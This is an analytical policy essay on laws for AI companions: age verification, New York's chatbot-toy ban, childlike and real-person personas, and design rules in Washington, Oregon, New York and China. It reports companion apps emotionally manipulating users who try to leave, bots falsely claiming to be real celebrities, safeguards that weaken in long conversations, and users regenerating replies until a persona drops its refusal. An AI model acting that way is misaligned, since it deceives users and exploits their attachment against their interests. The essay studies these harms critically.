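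Congress is also divided over what to pass. The House approved its own package of children's online safety bills on 29 June (PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026)). Several senators called it "toothless", and a Senate committee advanced four rival proposals, some of which concern chatbots (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). In November, senators were trying to attach a different measure, on lawsuits over child sexual exploitation, to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp's *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026)). If the GUARD Act does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

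| Rule | What it keeps from minors | Is a user's claim to be an adult enough? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1119 | Companions without the required protections | Not in a browser; an app signal may rest on one | Takes effect 1 January 2027, mostly from July |
| New York, S9051B | Twelve kinds of chatbot feature | No | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Australian codes | Sexual and certain other harmful material | No | In force since March 2026 |
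| GUARD Act | All AI companions | No, in the version first introduced | Not passed |
| New York toy ban | Toys with a built-in companion | No age check | Takes effect 22 February 2027 |

### New York's ban on chatbot toys

The toy ban avoids age checks because it applies to products made for children. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11144--B* (2026) forbids making or selling children's toys with an AI companion embedded in or integrated with them. It uses the federal definition, which depends on whether the manufacturer designed or intended the product for children aged 12 or younger. Inspectors can therefore examine the toy and its marketing, much as customs officers examine a doll, and nobody has to collect data about the buyer.

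Governor Kathy Hochul signed the ban on 24 November. She complained that some toys were "saying harmful things, planting ideas" (Hughes, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, 2026). She also worried about privacy and emotional manipulation, according to The Express Tribune's *New York bans AI chatbot toys for 5 years* (2026).

*New York bans AI toys with chatbots for children* (Kitson, 2026) describes the tests that preceded the law. The Public Interest Research Group's education fund, a consumer organisation, tested toys aimed at children between 3 and 12. Some toys discussed sexually explicit topics or gave advice that could be dangerous at home, and their safeguards weakened as conversations went on. Parental controls were often limited or missing. This is better evidence than most legislatures had when they banned childlike dolls, but it shows only that particular products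 were unsafe and leaves open whether a safe one could be made.

That may be a reason to make the ban temporary, and it expires after five years. In *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), the ban's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, compared the toys to a murderous talking doll in a 1963 episode of *The Twilight Zone* and said there was still time to act. An expiry date makes legislators look at the evidence again, which the German judges did not require for the doll ban. But the statute commissions no research, so in 2032 legislators may know little more than they do now.

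The ban also has a gap, because it takes its definition of an AI companion from New York's first companion law, which covers only systems that remember earlier sessions. A talking bear that kept no memory of earlier conversations might therefore remain legal, even if it discussed sex. S9051B would probably still apply to the bear because its definition is much broader, but the maker could keep selling the bear after removing the unsafe features.

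Banning a whole product works best when hardly any adults want it. An adult loses little if he can't buy a talking bear for a five-year-old. Banning companion apps would deprive millions of adults of them, so it would need a much stronger justification. Even a ban on toys becomes harder to apply as the children get older, because products for seventeen-year-olds are often the same ones that adults buy. A California bill, SB 867, would have imposed a four-year moratorium on toys with AI companions for anyone under 18. *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026), from the toy industry's The Genius of Play, reports that the state's Senate had passed the bill by June 2026.

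### How companies check adults now

Companies that offer sexual chatbots have checked ages in different ways. When a reporter for The Verge tried the "spicy" video mode of xAI's Grok in August 2025, it prompted her for her age once and required no proof. Italy's privacy regulator fined Replika's maker that year, partly because the company had no effective age checks.

OpenAI has been more cautious. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from that December. The company missed the date and postponed the feature again in March 2026. A 12% error rate would be a good reason to wait, because once erotica is allowed, a mistake would give a teenager access to sexual conversations as well as the wrong settings.

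In November 2025, Character.AI, which doesn't permit explicit content, stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. It estimates users' ages with its own model and sends doubtful cases to Persona, an identity-checking company. Pornhub's owner responded to the Texas law by blocking visitors from the state. An operator that dislikes New York's rules could block New Yorkers in the same way, although people with a VPN could still get in.

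These companies have mixed incentives to check ages, because every extra step at sign-up loses some paying adults. A company that checks properly is therefore at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. A legal duty to check can remove that disadvantage, but only if regulators also enforce it against small and foreign operators.

### What adults lose

The main objection to age checks is that adults have to give up some anonymity to use a lawful product. In her *Paxton* dissent, Kagan worried that a website might sell the information people give it about themselves and their viewing habits, lose it to hackers, or be subpoenaed for it. These risks could deter adults from looking at lawful material.

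Thomas's comparison with a shop doesn't fully answer her. A shop assistant looks at a driving licence and gives it back, while a website can copy it. The risk is greater with an AI companion, because the operator may also hold months of sexual and emotional conversations, and an identity document could link them to a name.

Many users have already given their names by paying with a bank card. People who use a free service under a pseudonym have not, however, and a card payment does not usually include a photograph. The operator can delete the documents, as New York requires, but users can't easily tell whether it has done so, and deletion does not help if hackers copy the documents first.

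It would be better to divide the information between two companies. France's media regulator requires pornographic websites to offer at least one "double anonymity" method, in which the website's operator learns that a visitor is an adult but not who he is, and the company checking his age doesn't learn which website he is visiting. California's draft regulations would allow similar cryptographic checks. For AI companions, this approach seems preferable to sending the operator a passport, although someone still has to examine evidence of age at the start, and a child could borrow an adult's credentials.

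In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for ITIF, Ambrose (2026) proposes avoiding the problem by relying more on parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. She argues that legislators are copying age verification and blanket bans from social media laws, where they have not worked. Parental controls don't affect adults' anonymity, but they depend on a parent who knows about the companion and sets them up, and the children most attached to a chatbot may be the ones whose parents have never heard of it.

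## Which sexual content can be banned for everyone?

An age check keeps minors out of an erotic chatbot but doesn't limit what adults can ask it for. Some content may be objectionable whoever the user is. The main candidates for a ban are personas that represent children, likenesses of real people who have not agreed, and scenes in which someone pretends to refuse sex or to be forced into it. Sex doll law offers many lessons about the first, a few about the second and almost none about the third.

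Such bans differ from the content rule in California's SB 243, which depends on the user's age. Once an operator knows a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop the companion from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. A persona that seduced a teenager in text without telling her to do anything might not break this rule. The rule also doesn't apply when an adult talks to a childlike persona.

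The Internet Watch Foundation (2026), a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images online, describes both situations. In one, a tester posing as a fifteen-year-old girl received sexual attention from a Character.AI persona. In the other, its analysts found companions modelled as children that invited users to act out scenes of abuse. SB 243 targets situations like the first, while a ban on childlike personas would address the second.

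### Childlike personas and the UK's 2026 offences

The Internet Watch Foundation's evidence comes largely from one website. The charity's analysts acted on 17 reports about the site between 1 June and 7 August 2025, according to its *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse*. Almost all the images showed children aged 11 to 13 and were in Category C, the least severe of the three categories British courts use. Some appeared in the gallery where users chose a persona. The analysts could not legally test whether the chatbots would generate such images, and the reports don't show how many people used the site.

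The charity worries that these companions make abuse seem normal and give offenders an "outlet" for sexual thoughts about children. Supporters of the substitution claim would see such an outlet as a benefit.

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, creates or extends several offences that might apply to such a site. None of the offences in the table was in force in August.

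| Offence | Maximum prison term | Does it reach sexual role-play in text? |
|---|---|---|
| Making, possessing or supplying a program or service made or adapted to create child abuse images | 5 years | No |
| Possessing advice on abusing children or, under the new Act, on creating abuse images | 3 years | Only if the text gives such advice |
| Running or moderating an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse | 10 years | Only if the operator intends to facilitate an offence on the Act's list |
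| Possessing realistic pornographic images of someone who is, or is pretending to be, under 16 | 3 years | No |

The offence about image generators could apply to a companion that also makes pictures, since the Act counts a service as a "thing" that someone can make or adapt. But the government's factsheet on the Act (2026) says the offence targets people who optimise AI models to produce abuse images, and will not criminalise AI developers. A general-purpose companion that produced such an image by mistake would therefore be an unlikely target, much less likely than a site that offered childlike personas and had adapted its image generator to undress them.

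Whether the offence applies can also depend on how realistic the images are. In England and Wales it covers generators of certain drawings and cartoons as well as realistic images, but in Scotland it covers only generators of photographs and images that look like them. This follows an older difference in the law. *Legal challenges in tackling AI generated child sexual abuse material*, a University of Edinburgh report, found that Scotland did not criminalise making or possessing unrealistic indecent images of children.

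None of the new offences covers a sexual conversation with a fictional child if it contains no pictures or practical advice. The Obscene Publications Act 1959 might cover it. Prosecutors already use the Act against people who sell childlike dolls, but it also applies to text, and in *R v GS* (2012) the Court of Appeal held that sending obscene messages to one person in an online chat can count as publishing them. An operator whose chatbot sends such messages to a user may therefore be publishing them too. The user may not be publishing their own messages, because a message typed to a machine may have no human reader.

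### The attempt to make unsafe chatbots a crime

The House of Lords wanted to go further, and on 18 March it approved amendments making it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content (RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026)). Baroness Kidron, who proposed them, complained that the government was instead taking a very broad power to regulate chatbots later, "not matched by substance" (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)). When the government offered in April to produce a report by the end of the year in place of her amendments, she called this "process not action" (Parallel Parliament).

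The government kept its power to extend the Online Safety Act, the 2023 law that requires internet companies to deal with illegal content. According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), the Act doesn't cover a chatbot if its users can't interact with one another through it, it doesn't search other websites or databases, and it doesn't generate pornography. Pornography that consists only of text doesn't count under the last condition, so a text-only erotic companion can fall outside the Act entirely.

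On 8 December the government opened a consultation on closing this gap, and the consultation runs until 26 January 2027. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) says operators would have to assess how likely their chatbots are to produce illegal content and reduce that likelihood. Fines could reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

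These duties would apply only to content that is already illegal. The Online Safety Act treats obscene material as child abuse content if it tends to encourage people to abuse children, and that could include text. But a regulator would have to decide whether a particular role-play encourages abuse, which raises the escalation claim again. The 2026 Act therefore partly meets CEASE's demand for action on "digital equivalents" of dolls for pictures, but hardly at all for conversation.

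### Can a test of appearance apply to text?

Most of the doll bans depend on whether an object looks like a child. A persona that exists only in text has no appearance, but a court can read its description and form an impression. New South Wales already expects courts to do this, because its definition of child abuse material includes material that "describes" someone who appears, or is implied, to be a child. In February 2026 a Sydney magistrate found a novelist guilty under such laws over a book whose main character behaves like a toddler during sex, even though the character's stated age is 18.

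Unlike a novel, an AI companion is only partly fixed in advance. Its profile, picture, voice and opening message stay much the same for every user, so a regulator can inspect them almost as a customs officer inspects a doll. The rest of its content depends on the conversation, and so partly on the user.

Suppose an operator offers a sexual companion whose profile gives its age as 21 but also says it is in primary school and has a small child's build. It speaks in a child's voice. There are at least three ways to judge this companion.

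The first option is to accept the persona's stated age. This rule is simple and predictable, and software can check it across millions of personas. But an operator could then make any persona legal by giving it an adult age. A seller who calls a childlike doll a "petite adult" is trying the same thing, and courts have generally not treated the label as decisive.

The second approach is to judge by overall impression. Eleanor Parkes (2025), who directs a charity against child exploitation in New Zealand, describes its use there in *Child-like Sex Dolls*. Sellers have given dolls adult-sized breasts to get around the law, but she says a doll's proportions, face, voice or behaviour can still make it childlike. Voice and behaviour can also be judged in a chatbot, and on this test the persona in the example would clearly represent a child.

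Such a test could follow the wording of the new British offence about images of under-16s, which depends on what a reasonable person would think after looking at the image and considering any accompanying sound or information. Someone pretending to be under 16 can count, unless it is "fanciful" that they are really that age. A similar rule for companions could exclude a middle-aged persona in a school uniform but still cover the one falsely presented as 21.

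The third approach is to ask what the user wanted. Intent is often easier to prove with a chatbot than with a doll, because the user's instructions may be on record. But punishing intent comes close to punishing fantasy. In *R v Sharpe* (2001), Canada's Supreme Court made an exception to the child pornography law for written material that someone creates alone and keeps only for personal use. A conversation with an AI companion may not qualify, since the software writes half of it and the company may keep a copy.

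| Situation | Judged by stated age | Judged by overall impression | Judged by user's intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile says 21, but the description and voice are a child's | Allowed | Banned | Depends on why the user chose it |
| User tells an adult persona to behave like a ten-year-old during sexual role-play | Allowed if only the profile counts | Banned once the persona complies | Banned |
| Persona is adult in every respect, but the user imagines a child | Allowed | Allowed | Banned, if anyone can prove it |

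Overall impression seems the best test for operators, because they write the profile, choose the voice, and can program a companion to refuse the request in the second row. The test will still produce mistakes, since some adults use baby talk with their partners, and a persona with a learning disability might seem young without representing a child. Removing a borderline persona does an operator little harm, but a user could go to prison. So if a legislature also wants to punish users, prosecutors should have to prove that the user knew the persona represented a child, as English prosecutors must prove that a buyer knew a doll was a prohibited import.

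### Likenesses of real people

A doll or persona that copies a real person has an identifiable victim, so the case for a ban doesn't depend on the escalation claim. More than 200,000 people in South Korea signed a petition against sex dolls after the Supreme Court allowed one to be imported in 2019. The petition warned that sellers might make dolls with the face of a celebrity or an acquaintance. In 2020 a Florida mother said that a childlike doll sold online was copied from a photograph of her eight-year-old daughter.

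A 2017 article in The Conversation raised the question of whether the law should treat a doll linked to a real child like a photograph of that child. The comparison is reasonable because both use a particular child's appearance for someone else's sexual purposes, though the doll can be made without abusing the child. Most American appeals courts have applied this reasoning to sexual images that use a real child's face.

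Adults can consent to the use of their likeness. RealDoll's maker has sold dolls modelled on pornographic performers, with their permission. A rule on adult likenesses should therefore ban only those made without consent, which makes it narrower than a ban on childlike dolls.

AI companions have made the problem more common. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's platforms hosted flirtatious chatbots posing as Taylor Swift and other celebrities without their permission. Some insisted they were the real person and produced realistic images of the celebrities in lingerie when users asked for intimate pictures.

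The law deals mainly with images. The 2026 Act makes it an offence to make or supply *Purported intimate image generators*, tools that produce fake intimate images. An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. Neither deals with a text-only erotic companion that imitates a former girlfriend, even one built from her old messages.

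In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah proposes a British bill that could cover that companion. It would ban anyone from creating a "digital twin" of a person without explicit consent. Her provisional definition includes replicas that simulate how someone thinks and have characteristics such as speech and personality, so a twin would not need a face. The bill is aimed largely at companies that build profiles of people to predict their behaviour, but it might also cover a satirical chatbot that imitates a politician. A ban limited to sexual personas of identifiable people would be easier to defend. It would also be easier to apply than a ban on childlike personas, since a name or a set of private messages usually shows who the persona is meant to be.

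A likeness rule would still be hard to enforce against someone who builds the companion at home and tells nobody. The person it imitates may never find out, just as she might never learn that a neighbour owns a doll with her face. So the rule will probably work best against operators and people who share a persona.

### Simulated refusal and coercion

The best-known dispute about sex robots that refuse sex concerned Roxxxy, which the American company TrueCompanion announced in 2010. One of its advertised personalities, "Frigid Farrah", would object if the owner touched the robot intimately. Critics said this personality invited men to simulate rape, which the company denied. It is doubtful whether customers ever received the robot.

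In *Robots, Rape, and Representation* (2017), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it is wrong to build a realistic female robot that refuses sex so that its owner can override the refusal. Even if the designer means the refusal to teach respect, some owners will experiment with ignoring it, which is a problem for Danaher's suggestion that robots should sometimes say no. But a robot that can't refuse may suggest that women always consent.

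A chatbot can partly solve this problem by refusing and then ending the scene. The user can't continue the conversation once it stops replying, whereas a robot's owner still has its body after it switches itself off. But many apps let users edit or regenerate replies, so a user can delete the refusal and try again until the persona complies. Operators could disable editing and regeneration after a refusal in a sexual scene.

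Whether a legislature should require this for adults is a separate question. British law already bans possessing realistic pornographic images of rape, and the 2026 Act adds images of strangulation or suffocation, with up to two years in prison for possession and five for publication. Both offences concern images, and a similar ban on text would be far broader because scenes of forced sex are common in novels, including romances that many women read. It would also have to distinguish a persona that refuses from two characters who have agreed to act out a refusal, and a short extract from a conversation may not show which is happening.

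There is also little evidence of harm. Harper, Lievesley and Wanless found that owners of adult dolls were no more inclined towards sexual aggression than other men, and no comparable survey covers people who role-play coercion with chatbots. A general ban seems hard to justify when there is no identifiable victim or childlike persona. Operators can forbid such scenes, and some users would welcome that, but a company can also do harm by imposing a rule suddenly.

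### What happened when Replika removed erotic role-play

A content rule can change an AI companion while its user still has it, whereas a ban on dolls can at most take the doll away. Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika around February 2023, when Italy's privacy regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data because of risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The removal also affected adults in other countries. Users complained that companions they regarded as partners had become cold or changed the subject, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide prevention information.

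Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, compared Reddit posts from before and after the change. Negative emotion and posts about mental health both increased. Many users thought their companion was no longer the same individual, and those who thought so tended to mourn it and to value the new version less. In related experiments, people who imagined such a change reacted similarly. Replika users also expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing various other products.

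This is good evidence of distress but not of how common or lasting it was. People who post on a forum about their companion are probably more attached than most users, and the researchers did not measure the same people's mental health before and after the update.

Later studies have found similar reactions to other changes. For *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), Jaime Banks questioned 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed in September 2023. Some described the closure as a death, while others saw it as losing a piece of software. Some tried to recreate their companion on another service. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts protesting against OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o in August 2025. Users objected to losing a companion or a tool they relied on, but having no choice also helped turn private complaints into a collective protest. So the harm may come partly from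 how a company makes a change, even when nothing sexual is involved.

The harm that removing content does to users is not a good reason to keep childlike personas or sexual imitations of people who never agreed. It is a stronger reason not to remove all erotic content for adults, because many more people would lose something lawful and the benefit to anyone else is harder to show. When Luka restored the old version for existing users, it effectively admitted that the change had hurt them. If a law had required the removal, the legislature could not have promised the same remedy.

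## Which design features can be restricted?

Content bans limit what an AI companion can depict, but legislators have also begun to restrict how it behaves toward its user, whatever the topic. Doll laws offer little precedent for this. A silent doll has only a body, so the rules on its design cover materials, as in ISO 3533, or appearance, as in the bans on childlike dolls. Its maker is also paid at the sale and gains little if the owner uses it more.

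Operators of AI companions usually earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, all of which bring in more if users keep coming back. Operators therefore have a reason to make users attached, and the trials described earlier suggest that attachment can grow while enjoyment falls. The new design rules mostly address the behaviour that produces this attachment.

### What Washington and Oregon restrict

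Washington's HB 2225 requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a companion to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship" with a minor. The duty applies if the operator knows that the user is a minor or if the companion is aimed at minors. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the version that the state's House passed, gives eight examples:

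- prompting the user to come back "for emotional support or companionship";
- "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use";
- "mimicking romantic partnership or building romantic bonds";
- simulating "emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when the user wants to end a conversation, cut down or delete the account;
- promoting isolation from family and friends, or complete reliance on the companion for emotional support;
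- encouraging minors to keep things from their parents or "other trusted adults";
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to return often;
- asking for gifts, in-app purchases or other spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship".

The enacted law keeps the general wording and includes several examples, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). The separate rule against claiming to be human also protects adults.

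Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has a similar rule about goodbyes. When an operator knows that someone is under 18, or has good grounds to think so, it must try to prevent "unsolicited messages of simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment" and other attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy when the user wants to leave. The bill also restricts "a system of rewards or affirmations", delivered "either on a variable schedule or otherwise", whose purpose is to reinforce behaviour or maximise the time a minor spends with the companion. It doesn't mention gifts or payments.

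On a variable schedule, the user can't predict when rewards will come. Slot machines work this way, and unpredictable rewards can keep people repeating an action even after the rewards become rare. An AI companion could similarly send an unusually affectionate message or a new picture only now and then. However, Oregon's rule depends on the purpose of the rewards. If a company trains a model to keep people talking, the model may start producing affectionate messages only occasionally without anyone having planned it, and a prosecutor or parent would struggle to prove a purpose.

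Oregon's rule on romance is ambiguous. It requires operators to prevent statements that would lead a reasonable person to believe they are talking to a human, "including" statements that claim the companion is "sentient or human", simulate emotional dependence, or simulate romantic interest. Read literally, the rule might not cover a persona that told a fourteen-year-old, "I'm only software, but I'm in love with you." A court could instead read it as forbidding every statement on the list, whether or not the statement misleads anyone. That reading better fits a law about protecting minors, but the legislature could have avoided the problem by making romance a separate item, as Washington did.

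### New York's twelve unsafe features

New York's second companion law has the longest list of features to keep from minors. The New York State Senate bill treats a chatbot as having an unsafe feature if, at any point in a conversation, it does one of these things:

1. suggests that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or capable of human emotions;
2. states or implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure;
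3. presents its output as personal opinions or emotional appeals;
4. flatters the user or behaves sycophantically;
5. brings up the user's emotions without being asked, beyond responding directly to a prompt;
6. uses information about the user's health, wellbeing or personal life from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago;
7. deceives minors about being a machine that isn't sentient;
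8. has any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general has identified it in regulations;
9. endorses, promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, unlawful use of drugs or alcohol, or abuse of either;
10. encourages the user to keep conversations secret, withdraw from other people, or avoid help from professionals or suitable adults;
11. produces output that puts engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails;
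12. produces, describes or facilitates sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

The items on self-harm, secrecy and sexual content target obvious dangers, but some of the others would also restrict ordinary conversation. The first item could stop a chatbot from playing Abraham Lincoln in a history lesson, or even a dragon in a bedtime story, because a dragon is a living creature.

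The rule on memory could make a chatbot less safe. Suppose a thirteen-year-old mentions a nut allergy on Monday and asks for a biscuit recipe on Tuesday. The chatbot couldn't take the allergy into account, because it is health information. The same wording seems to cover suicidal thoughts mentioned in an earlier session. New York's first companion law, which the new one expressly leaves in place, requires a protocol for users who express such thoughts, but it is unclear whether this requirement would permit an operator to use the earlier session.

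### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

The best evidence for restricting a particular feature concerns users' attempts to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. Across three sets of conversations, people did so between 11.5% and 23.2% of the time, but in some of the longest conversations they did so more than half the time. A rule about goodbyes would therefore matter most to the heaviest users.

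The researchers then tested six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two people classified each reply.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 |
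|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 (59%) |
| Talkie | 114 (57%) |
| Replika | 62 (31%) |
| Character.AI | 53 (26.5%) |
| Chai | 27 (13.5%) |
| Flourish | 0 |

The usually quoted share, 37.4%, leaves out Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation; the share across all six apps was about 31%. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics were claiming that the companion would suffer if abandoned, pressing the user for an answer, hinting at something the user would miss, and describing the companion physically holding the user back.

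De Freitas and colleagues attribute the difference between Flourish and the others to what the companies wanted from their apps. That is plausible, but they had only one wellbeing app to compare with the rest. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character such as a possessive vampire may cling to the user because it was written to be possessive. Still, the apps differed so much that such replies aren't inevitable.

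To test whether the tactics work, the team asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion called Jessie for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of six replies to the goodbye. Participants could then leave at once or continue for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
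| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| "Grabs" the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

The paper's largest reported increase, fourteen times, sounds more dramatic than it is because people wrote almost nothing after a neutral goodbye. The most effective reply kept people in the conversation for a little over a minute longer. But an app can use the same trick every night. Curiosity kept people there after the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five replies. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the continued conversations. In about three-quarters, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely even when Jessie's replies were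 rude.

Two follow-up experiments by the same team make the curiosity tactic look more worrying. In one, with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship. In the other, 1,137 people read one of the goodbyes and imagined using the app. Those who saw a needy or coercive reply were much more inclined to give up the app and warn others about it than those who saw a neutral reply. Those who saw the curiosity tactic were not. Companies may therefore drop needy and coercive replies to protect their reputation, but they have little commercial reason to drop the curiosity tactic, which works best.

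Washington's and Oregon's rules on goodbyes may well not cover a teasing hint such as "I want to say one more thing". Both rules target distress, loneliness, guilt and abandonment, and the hint expresses none of these. Washington could still treat it as discouraging a break, or rely on the general words before the examples in its rule, but Oregon has fewer such options. New York's ban on emotional appeals would cover "Please don't leave, I need you", but probably not a teasing hint.

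All these experiments tested adults in single sessions with a companion that was new to them, and their goodbyes followed a script. The results show that a chatbot can delay someone's departure, but not that repeated delays lead to dependence or that teenagers react the same way.

### China's measures on human-like AI

China has a simpler rule that covers adults. When a user asks to stop, the operator must end the service promptly and must not prolong the interaction to keep the user from leaving. The rule seems to cover appeals to curiosity as well as guilt, because it depends on whether the companion obstructs the exit, not on the emotion it displays. It is unclear whether "I'm heading off now" counts as a request to stop, since the rule refers to requests made through a window, a voice command or a keyword.

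This rule is part of the measures on human-like interactive AI that the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued in April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July. Carnegie Endowment (2026) said the impact of an earlier draft would depend on whether it covered only companions or almost all chatbots. The final measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't involve such interaction.

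City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's full Japanese translation of the measures, contains several other design rules:

- Operators can't indulge users so excessively that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer.
- They can't manipulate users psychologically into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests.
- Replacing human contact, controlling users' minds and encouraging dependence can't be goals of the service.
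- Operators can't offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and need a parent's consent to offer other human-like services to children under fourteen.
- After every two hours of continuous use, they must remind users how long they have been talking.

The measures also show the drawbacks of protecting adults this way. An operator has to monitor intimate conversations to notice dependence or extreme mood changes. It must notify a guardian or emergency contact if a user's life appears to be in danger or the user faces a serious financial loss. The same article that prohibits encouraging dependence also prohibits content that opposes "core socialist values", so a regulator could use its powers over companions for political censorship.

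The measures ban obscene and pornographic content for users of all ages, but they don't mention robots or bodies. Reports that they bar sexual features in humanoid robots therefore overstate their scope. If a robot's software provided continuing emotional interaction, the ban would probably apply to its sexual conversation. The measures would not cover a robot that had a sexual body but no such software, although other Chinese laws might.

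On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry published a separate proposal that does cover robots' bodies, a draft ethics standard for humanoid robots. The draft would limit "excessive emotional companionship" and require consent for "intimate" physical interaction, according to The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026). The user would have to give this consent in advance, so the rule doesn't address whether a robot should be able to refuse sex. The requirement also suggests that the ministry isn't proposing to ban intimate contact altogether. The draft isn't yet in force, and the deadline for comments is 9 December, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China wants every humanoid robot to have a one-click off switch* (2026).

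The draft's most original idea is a one-click switch that turns off a robot's emotional mode. Stan (2026), in *Humanoid robot ethics standard*, reports the ministry's concern that distorted emotional bonds with robots threaten human dignity. A switch seems a modest response to so serious a concern, since the most attached owners are the least likely to use it. But it would leave the choice with owners, who could also turn the emotional mode back on, unlike the Replika users whose companions changed overnight.

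Such robots already have a market. In June 2026 the Chinese company UBTech launched lifelike companion androids priced from about $17,600 to $146,000. Yicai Global's *DroidUp CEO Warns of Ethical Risks Around Emotional Companion Robots* reports 13,361 pre-orders, compared with 1,079 sales of the company's full-size industrial humanoid the previous year.

The table compares the measures with the three American laws. The American rules apply only to minors unless the table says otherwise.

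| Feature | Washington | Oregon | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be human | Restricted for all ages | Restricted | Restricted | Operator must make clear that it is AI, for all ages |
| Claiming to have feelings | Only some, such as distress at a goodbye | Claims of sentience; distress at a goodbye | Any human emotion | Not named |
| Discouraging the user from leaving | Guilt and distress; discouraging breaks | Guilt and distress | Emotional appeals | Any obstruction, for all ages |
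| Romantic bonds with minors | Restricted | Restricted, but unclearly worded | Restricted | Banned |
| Asking for gifts or payments to keep the relationship | Restricted | Not named | Not named | Not named, but guardians can limit spending |
| Unpredictable rewards | Not named | Restricted | Not named | Not named |

### A general duty instead of a list

Every column has gaps that companies can exploit. Jon Pincus, who runs a privacy newsletter, pointed out another in *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, which covers his testimony on Washington's bill. He argued that a chatbot's most powerful manipulative technique is to call itself "I", which the bill's list omitted. He offered no evidence for ranking it first, and a ban would affect almost every chatbot. But he was right that legislators can list only the techniques they have thought of,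 and a company that trains a model to maximise conversation time may end up with ones nobody anticipated.

One alternative is a general duty of care, under which an operator must take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. A duty of loyalty is stricter, because it forbids an operator to put its own interests ahead of the user's. Suppose an AI companion messages a lonely man every evening at the time he usually goes out to meet friends. A duty of care would normally require proof that this harmed him, which might be hard to establish. Under a duty of loyalty, it could be enough to prove that the operator chose that time to keep him at home and talking.

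The idea is older than AI companions. In 2016 the law professor Jack Balkin argued that some online companies should have duties like those of doctors and lawyers, because people depend on these companies and trust them with sensitive information. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), by Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, develops this into a proposal to stop companies from designing products that work against the best interests of people who trust them with their data. The argument suits AI companions better than search engines, because companions encourage users to confide in them and often tell them they care.

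In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and that a company whose business depends on keeping users engaged can't easily be loyal to both shareholders and users. Being loyal to a customer might sometimes mean encouraging them to leave. A vague duty probably wouldn't make a companion company do that, so the objection supports having some specific rules as well.

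California's SB 1119 is closer to a duty of care than to a list of restricted features. Levy reports that it requires risk assessments and independent audits, and that developers must show how they tried to eliminate the risks. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told him that other states could follow either California's approach or New York's. Auditors can examine new techniques without a new law, but the quality of an audit depends heavily on the auditor, whom the company may be paying.

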